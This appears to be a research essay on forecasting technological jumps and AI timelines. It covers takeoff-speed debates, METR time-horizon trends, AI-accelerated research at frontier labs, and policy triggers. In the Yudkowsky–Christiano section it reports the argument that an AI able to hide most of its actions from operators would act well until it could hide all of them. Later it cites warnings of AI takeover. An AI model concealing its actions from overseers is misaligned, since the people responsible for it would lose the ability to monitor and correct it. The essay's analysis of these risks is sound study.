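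According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers chose the shape and starting point of each trend by judgement, and one of them decided whether each jump was clear enough to count. Grace thinks that more work might change one or two of the ten largest events but probably not more than three. It therefore looks safe to say that some very large jumps have occurred, but not to rely on the estimates of their size in years.

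### A count that did not look for jumps

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had probably not been thinking about jumps. Sempere read about each one and judged that 19 had probably jumped at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps looked big, which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies. Sempere guessed that about a third of those twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four, or 8 per cent.

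This is one person's rough count. Sempere suspected that anyone interested in jumps would see too many of them, and there is some evidence for that. Of the eight technologies that AI Impacts had also examined, Sempere thought seven had plausibly had a big jump, while AI Impacts found big jumps in only three.

Big jumps were also rare in any particular year. Leaving out printing, which jumped in the fifteenth century, Sempere found that the first big jump came on average 88 years after a technology began, counting from 1750 for technologies that began earlier. That is roughly a 1 per cent chance a year for technologies that jump at all. A forecaster with no other information should therefore not expect a big jump next year, but should not be surprised by one at some point in a technology's life.

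### Useless first versions

A new technology often gives some warning because its first version hardly works. Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts study, noticed this in many cases. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first laser was too dim to photograph for publication. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, and it failed within weeks. First versions are often this poor because inventors find it easier to make something work at all if they can ignore cost, comfort and reliability.

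Improvement tends to speed up after a jump. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years before the laser, and about every six months for more than 15 years afterwards. In AI Impacts' data, 14 of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply had a jump at the same time as one of those changes, so a jump may be a sign that more fast progress is coming.

Korzekwa names the atomic bomb as the clearest exception to the pattern that first versions are poor. Fissile material was so scarce, and the war so urgent, that the project solved most of the practical problems before it tested anything. An outsider waiting for a weak first bomb would have had no warning. Whether the other cases are exceptions depends on which version counts as the first. mRNA vaccines are an exception if their history begins with the COVID-19 shots of 2020, which were excellent, but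 not if it begins with CureVac's rabies trial, where the vaccine was poor.

The amount of warning a first version gives also varies widely. Surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months of the first laser. In 1954 a computer translated a few dozen carefully chosen Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words, and its makers predicted that machine translation would be solved within three to five years, but it took about sixty. A poor first version is decent evidence that a better one will follow, but it is little help in predicting when.

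Korzekwa also found that experts usually disagreed about what would work until somebody made it work. Several scientists on the Manhattan Project expected the bomb to fail completely. Doubts and misunderstandings delayed penicillin by about ten years. But these experts generally agreed on what the problem was and knew what they were unsure about. Expert disagreement is therefore weak evidence that a technology is far away. Korzekwa drew these patterns from the same biased sample and did not test them statistically. He estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

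### Whether and when

One way to correct for famous successes is to take a list of forecasts and count the failures too. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale from a remarkable prediction, through "not yet", to "What were they thinking?" About 45 per cent received an average rating of good or better, the threshold for counting a forecast as accurate.

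Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, argues that Kahn and Wiener expected a far better result. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They also gave each of 25 "less likely" innovations on a second list even odds "give or take a factor of five", or a chance between 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have thought each item on the first list more than 83 per cent likely. Muehlhauser concedes that the book is ambiguous about whether Kahn and Wiener were making predictions, and there is no survey from 1967 to show how other experts would have done.

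The list does not show whether it is easier to foresee that something will happen than to foresee when. Both "not yet" and "just wrong" counted as failures, so the 45 per cent mixes late arrivals with bad ideas. Predicting whether something will happen can also never be harder than predicting when, because a forecast that gets the date right must get the event right too. A forecast with no deadline can never fail, because its author can always say "not yet". Jenner's undated prediction that smallpox would disappear came true, but it was no help to anyone planning a vaccination programme.

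Fye and colleagues offer better evidence. In their sample, expert forecasts had the highest number of predicted events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were more accurate about the date. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, which their data could not explain. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) also found that forecasts about computing and communications did best, by a wide margin. Moore's law may be part of the reason, but some of the best-rated forecasts, such as "pervasive business use of computers", were also broad enough to come true in many ways.

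The worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Hibernation depended on a discovery that nobody made. Nuclear explosives already existed in 1967, so that forecast depended only on enough people wanting to use them, but it still failed.

### Which comparisons survive

Each of the seven candidate features, from a known mechanism to parallel routes, fits some cases and not others. A closer fit would not have proved much, because a feature can match this few cases by chance. If a coin toss decided whether a feature was present in each case, the feature would still match the outcomes in at least five of the seven cases 23 per cent of the time. With seven such features, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one would match that well. The features are useful as questions to ask about a new technology, but seven cases are too few to rank them.

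Comparing two forecasts of the same event is safer, because the same measure and period apply to both. Insiders forecast the atomic bomb better than outsiders did, and in April 2020 Moderna gave a more accurate date for its vaccine than outside experts did two months later. But insiders at the GPS programme were wrong by almost a decade. The difference seems to be how much control insiders had, since the Manhattan Project could overcome most obstacles by spending more and the GPS programme could not.

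The gap between foreseeing a device and foreseeing its uses also appears within single cases. The people who correctly foresaw the GPS satellites were wrong about who would use them, and much the same happened with the laser. Hindsight is less of a problem here because the errors are recorded in documents from the time.

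## What this means for estimating AI timelines

People who argue about AI timelines, the estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability, often disagree about something else, such as takeoff speed (the pace of change once AI nears or passes human level) or whether progress will be smooth. Any combination of timeline, takeoff speed and smoothness is possible. AI could reach human level in 2040 and transform the economy within weeks, or reach it next year and take decades to change much.

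### How the three get merged

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, first separates speed from continuity, so a takeoff can be fast and continuous or slow and discontinuous. But it then calls continuity a measure of "surprise" and describes a continuous takeoff as one that follows smooth, predictable trends.

The atomic bomb was a jump that had a schedule, and solar power followed a steady trend that official forecasters missed. These cases are reasons not to assume that smooth progress is predictable or that jumps are unpredictable. A government that makes this assumption will be too relaxed if it expects smooth progress, and may give up on planning if it expects a jump.

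Smooth progress can also be very fast. Something that doubles every month never jumps, but after a year it is about 4,000 times larger. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI progress is continuous. In the model, AI still goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

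Short timelines can also go with slow takeoff. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level systems soon but expect them to change the world slowly. To draw out this view, she asks people to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year.

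People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will improve itself for months, with little visible change in physical technology, and then make centuries of progress in months or less. Others think AI must also automate factories and chip-making before the feedback loop starts, so the same progress would take years. Sceptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly. All three groups could agree that advanced AI will arrive in 2028, so a government that knows only the arrival date can predict very little about 2030.

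### Gradual causes and abrupt effects

Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes 23 years.

He expects slow takeoff because a slightly worse system will probably precede any incredibly intelligent one and would have nearly as large an effect. If so, the world would be changing dramatically and obviously for years before the most powerful systems arrived.

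In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano differed mainly over the second reason. Yudkowsky argues that a forerunner's effects can be far smaller than those of the technology that follows it. He illustrates this with the neutron multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons that each neutron in a chain reaction produces in the next generation. Suppose two reactors each start with 1,000 neutrons, one with a factor of 0.999 and the other with a factor of 1.001, a difference of only 0.2 per cent. After 10,000 generations, the first has no neutrons left and the second has about 22 million. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI could behave similarly, with improvements that die out below some threshold and compound above it.

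He also gives reasons why the public might see little beforehand. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of its actions from its operators would have reason to behave well until it could hide all of them. Regulation also keeps new technology out of the economy, so he expects world output to stay on trend until the change comes, which would leave no warning in growth statistics.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also interpret human evolution differently. Chimpanzees have brains quite similar to ours but nothing like our effect on the world, which looks like a jump in ability. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build power stations, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replies that this shows only that the two cases differ, and that humans still prove a small change in design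 can produce very general ability.

Yudkowsky's examples refute the idea that similar systems must have similar effects, but they don't show that AI will follow the reactor's pattern. Physicists knew that the critical factor was 1, but nobody has established what the equivalent quantity is for AI, or whether there is one. Events since 2021 have not settled whether AI will follow that pattern. Weaker systems have turned out to be valuable, as Christiano expected, but at the end of 2025 three leading developers had a combined revenue rate of $30 billion a year, only about 0.03 per cent of world output.

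### Whether the outside world sets the pace

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, April 2025) discusses another reason takeoff might be slow. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks AI has to learn many tasks inside real organisations, by meeting unusual cases and failing at them. Customers and firms will tolerate only so many failures, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences, and this limits how quickly AI can improve at such work. He expects AI's effects to spread gradually over decades.

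Cotra's main objection is that AI may not need to learn on the job. Developers could train systems on games, code and simulations, where data is easy to get, and the skills might carry over to messier work. She worries that companies will apply AI mostly to AI research and put little effort into other products until AI is extremely capable. People outside would then feel the change suddenly, even if progress inside the companies had been smooth.

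AI forecasters also have different events in mind. An economy in which AI does every job must wait for the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and courts, while a dangerous use needs only one adopter, who may be ignoring the rules. Civilian GPS, for example, needed millions of buyers, but the atomic bomb needed only one government.

Narayanan said he would change his mind if a general personal assistant worked reliably without special preparation, or if there were evidence from inside AI companies that staff were quickly handing over broad responsibilities to AI, including team leadership and large sums of money. He assumes there will be warning signs, and says that if none appear, the most likely reason is that people have not measured the right things. But the warning then depends on access to the companies, which outsiders mostly lack.

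Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) develop Narayanan's earlier argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. Their argument is strongest for the economy as a whole and weaker for AI research, where the developer is also the customer and can reorganise its own work.

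### An ability known only to within a factor of 100

We can quantify how hard it is to predict when AI will gain an ability whose threshold nobody knows by using METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update puts the best models at about a working week, or 40 hours, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

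Suppose that running a research project without help requires a horizon somewhere between one month of work (about 167 hours) and 100 months, which is just over eight years. If D is the doubling time and F is the factor by which the threshold is uncertain, then

spread of possible dates = D × log₂ F

When the factor F is 100, the spread is log₂ F, or 6.64 doublings. The table starts from 40 hours and gives the arrival dates for both ends of the range.

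| Doubling time | Arrival if a month's work is enough | Arrival if it takes 100 months' work | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's first estimate) | 14 months | 61 months | 47 months |
| 4.8 months (a different set of tasks) | 10 months | 42 months | 32 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 35 months | 27 months |
| 3.6 months (the latest figure) | 7 months | 31 months | 24 months |

Faster progress halves the spread between the first row and the last, so the date becomes easier to forecast in months. It also halves the time before the earliest date. The forecast is therefore no more precise relative to the time remaining, since the latest date is about four times as far off as the earliest in every row.

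The 4.8-month figure comes from *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's approach to other tasks. On those tasks, the horizon rose from about 24 minutes in June 2023 to about 38 hours in February 2026, a nearly 100-fold increase in 32 months.

Measurement error has a fairly small effect on estimated timelines. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could still make the time horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. That would shift the arrival date by about four months at the current rate and by more than eight at the old one.

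A larger objection is that benchmark tasks may be much easier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, arrival would come about 18 months later. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, the delay would keep growing.

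Workplace data could understate AI progress. Cotra pointed out to Narayanan that if programmers hand AI every problem it can solve, the problems left over are the ones it can't, so AI's share of the remaining problems may not rise even as AI improves. Similarly, staff may give agents harder work as the agents get better. However, this effect seems unlikely to account for a factor of 33.

Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no scale for AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature. Going from one-month to two-month tasks may be a much smaller or much larger improvement than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. The "factor of 100" therefore has a meaning only on METR's measure, and a steady doubling time on that measure doesn't guarantee steady progress towards the ability we care about.

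### AI that speeds up AI research

The table assumes that the doubling time stays the same. It may not, because AI now does part of the research that improves AI.

Small changes in doubling time add up quickly. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the 6.64 doublings would take about 18 months instead of 24. If each took 10 per cent longer, they would take about 32 months. The acceleration could not continue indefinitely, because any number of doublings would then fit into 36 months. Something would have to slow it down before then, but nobody knows what or when.

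The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

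Cotra works out what a doubling of progress would require of researchers. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If methods add s a year to the logarithm of a model's effective computing power and hardware adds c, the total is s + c. To double the total while hardware grows as before, methods must contribute

2(s + c) − c = 2s + c

which is 2 + c/s times as much as before. If hardware contributes between half as much as methods and the same amount, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

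New methods take experiments as well as thinking, and experiments need computing power too. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, researchers' work must increase four- to nine-fold to make discoveries come two to three times as fast. She raises the estimate to about ten-fold, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when progress is fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve-fold.

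The result depends heavily on the starting figure. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 than 2, and at 1.3 the same arithmetic gives researchers a speed-up of only 2.1 to 2.6. A tenfold speed-up is also a demanding claim, because even if AI did nine-tenths of a researcher's work instantly and left the other tenth unchanged, the researcher would be at most ten times as fast.

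OpenAI's figures make that look high. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The two companies may differ, and an agent can save time on a task without finishing it. But researchers whose agents fail at half of such tasks probably still have more than a tenth of their old work to do.

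AI has done worse on tests of original research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

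Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check its answers, but a choice of research direction is much harder to check. This would explain why AI runs experiments better than it chooses them. If progress is limited by how well research directions are chosen, the acceleration at Anthropic could level off once AI has taken over the routine work, but it could continue if the limit is experiments and engineering. Cotra says that extrapolating compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, but she calls this extrapolation naive, and the tests of original research are a good reason to agree with her.

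### What developers know first

An outsider can only extrapolate from models that companies have released. If a company uses a model privately for four months before releasing it, and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the public record is behind by a factor of more than two.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that there had been one step up and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but that this argument fails when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

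Companies also choose what to publish. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which read both, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

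Access to unpublished evidence did not remove insiders' uncertainty. METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Insiders' schedules still deserve some weight, though the GPS schedule is a reason for caution. OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

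### Moving estimates and moving definitions

In the most recent large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, from 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to use the machines, moved from 2164 to 2116.

A shift of 13 years in one year is a reason to be wary of both dates. There was real news in between, including the release of ChatGPT. But if researchers' estimates keep moving in the same direction, as the vaccine forecasts of 2020 did, the earlier ones gave too little weight to progress that people could already see. Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets and models based on computing power have also shifted to earlier dates, and think this strengthens the evidence. It does so only somewhat, because the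 same few AI releases influenced all of these forecasts.

Statements from late 2026 give much earlier dates:

| Who | What would arrive | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Ege Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion, before 2029 | About 20% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | The same | Above 50% |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

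The first three estimates come from Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which introduces a debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo. An intelligence explosion here means AI rapidly improving itself. Patel's own estimate comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*. Earlier in the year, Patel had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel's estimate changed.

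Christiano has also become more alarmed. Forbes Australia quotes him telling an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and Mowshowitz reports that he thinks a takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Christiano is the best-known advocate of gradual takeoff, so his case shows that expecting gradual change doesn't commit anyone to a distant date.

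These estimates refer to different events. The 2023 survey's forecasts for machines that can do every task better than people and for machines that do all the work are 69 years apart. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, reports that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can double or triple their median forecast by changing how they define it. Sarma and colleagues report that even when the event is the same, changing how the question is framed can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

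Cotra's definition of fully automated AI research shows how precise a milestone needs to be. On her definition, AI research is fully automated if the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 per cent. A much weaker milestone is the point at which research could first continue without people, however slowly. Someone might reasonably expect the weaker milestone years before the stronger one and call both "automated AI research".

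Differences in definition don't explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues stress that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Erdil and Kokotajlo answered the same question, and one said 20 per cent while the other said more than 50. Patel reports that both consider the gap fairly small, because either figure is high enough that governments need a serious plan.

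### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues give similar advice. They want governments to stop asking when artificial general intelligence will arrive and to prepare for a range of possible futures, including ones in which it arrives very soon. They point out that defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also want governments to name in advance the observations that would make them change their plans, such as an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

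Scenario planning is useful for AI because timeline estimates range from next year to the next century, but it still requires probabilities. A government can write ten plans cheaply but can afford to build the defences for only a few, so it has to judge which scenarios are likely.

The triggers have to come early enough to leave time for a response. METR's time horizon is about one working week and doubles every 3.6 months, so if the trend holds, it would reach two weeks in less than four months and four weeks in about seven. If a government needs two years to pass a law and set up an agency, the horizon would double 6.7 times in that period, growing about a hundredfold. The trigger would therefore have to be set at about a hundredth of the level that worries the government. At the old seven-month doubling time, about an eleventh of that level would have been enough.

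A trigger set at one per cent of the dangerous level will look premature to almost everyone when it goes off. Officials would have to commit beforehand to acting on it, or shorten the response by drafting the law and hiring the staff in advance. Shortening the response seems easier, and governments did something similar for the COVID-19 vaccines when they paid for factories before the trials had finished.

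The trigger about AI research is harder to use. OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of one class of research task, 79 per cent of another and 25 per cent of a third, so whether the company is near the halfway mark, well past it or far short of it depends on which tasks are counted. Outsiders can't check these figures. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to develop a standard way of measuring how much of their research AI does, but they expect companies to hesitate to share the results with competitors. The METR assessment is an example of both the benefit and the difficulty of sharing such information, since Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access but kept most of the key evidence private.

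### Asking AI for the forecast

Language models wrote most of the first draft of the report by Sarma and colleagues, under the direction of human researchers who checked the facts. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can also forecast, using six models and 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. The main results are for advances that came after each model's training data ended.

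The models were good at guessing how an advance would happen. Given four possible approaches to a problem, GPT-5.4 picked the one that worked 79 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49 per cent of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57 per cent of the time. Knowing how an advance would happen did little to help the models predict when, as has often been true of people.

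All six models also predicted that advances would come later than they did. GPT-5.4's dates were 9.5 months too late on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's were 12.6 months too late. GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029 for one finding about opioid drugs that came out in December 2025.

Part of this error comes from the design of the test, which includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster in 2024 would expect some possible discoveries to take ten years, and would often be right. But the test excludes the ones that took that long, so the forecaster's predicted dates for the rest would mostly err by being too late. The near-random answers on whether advances would happen are therefore stronger evidence against the models than the late dates are. Subtracting nine months from an AI model's forecast of an AI milestone would be a mistake.
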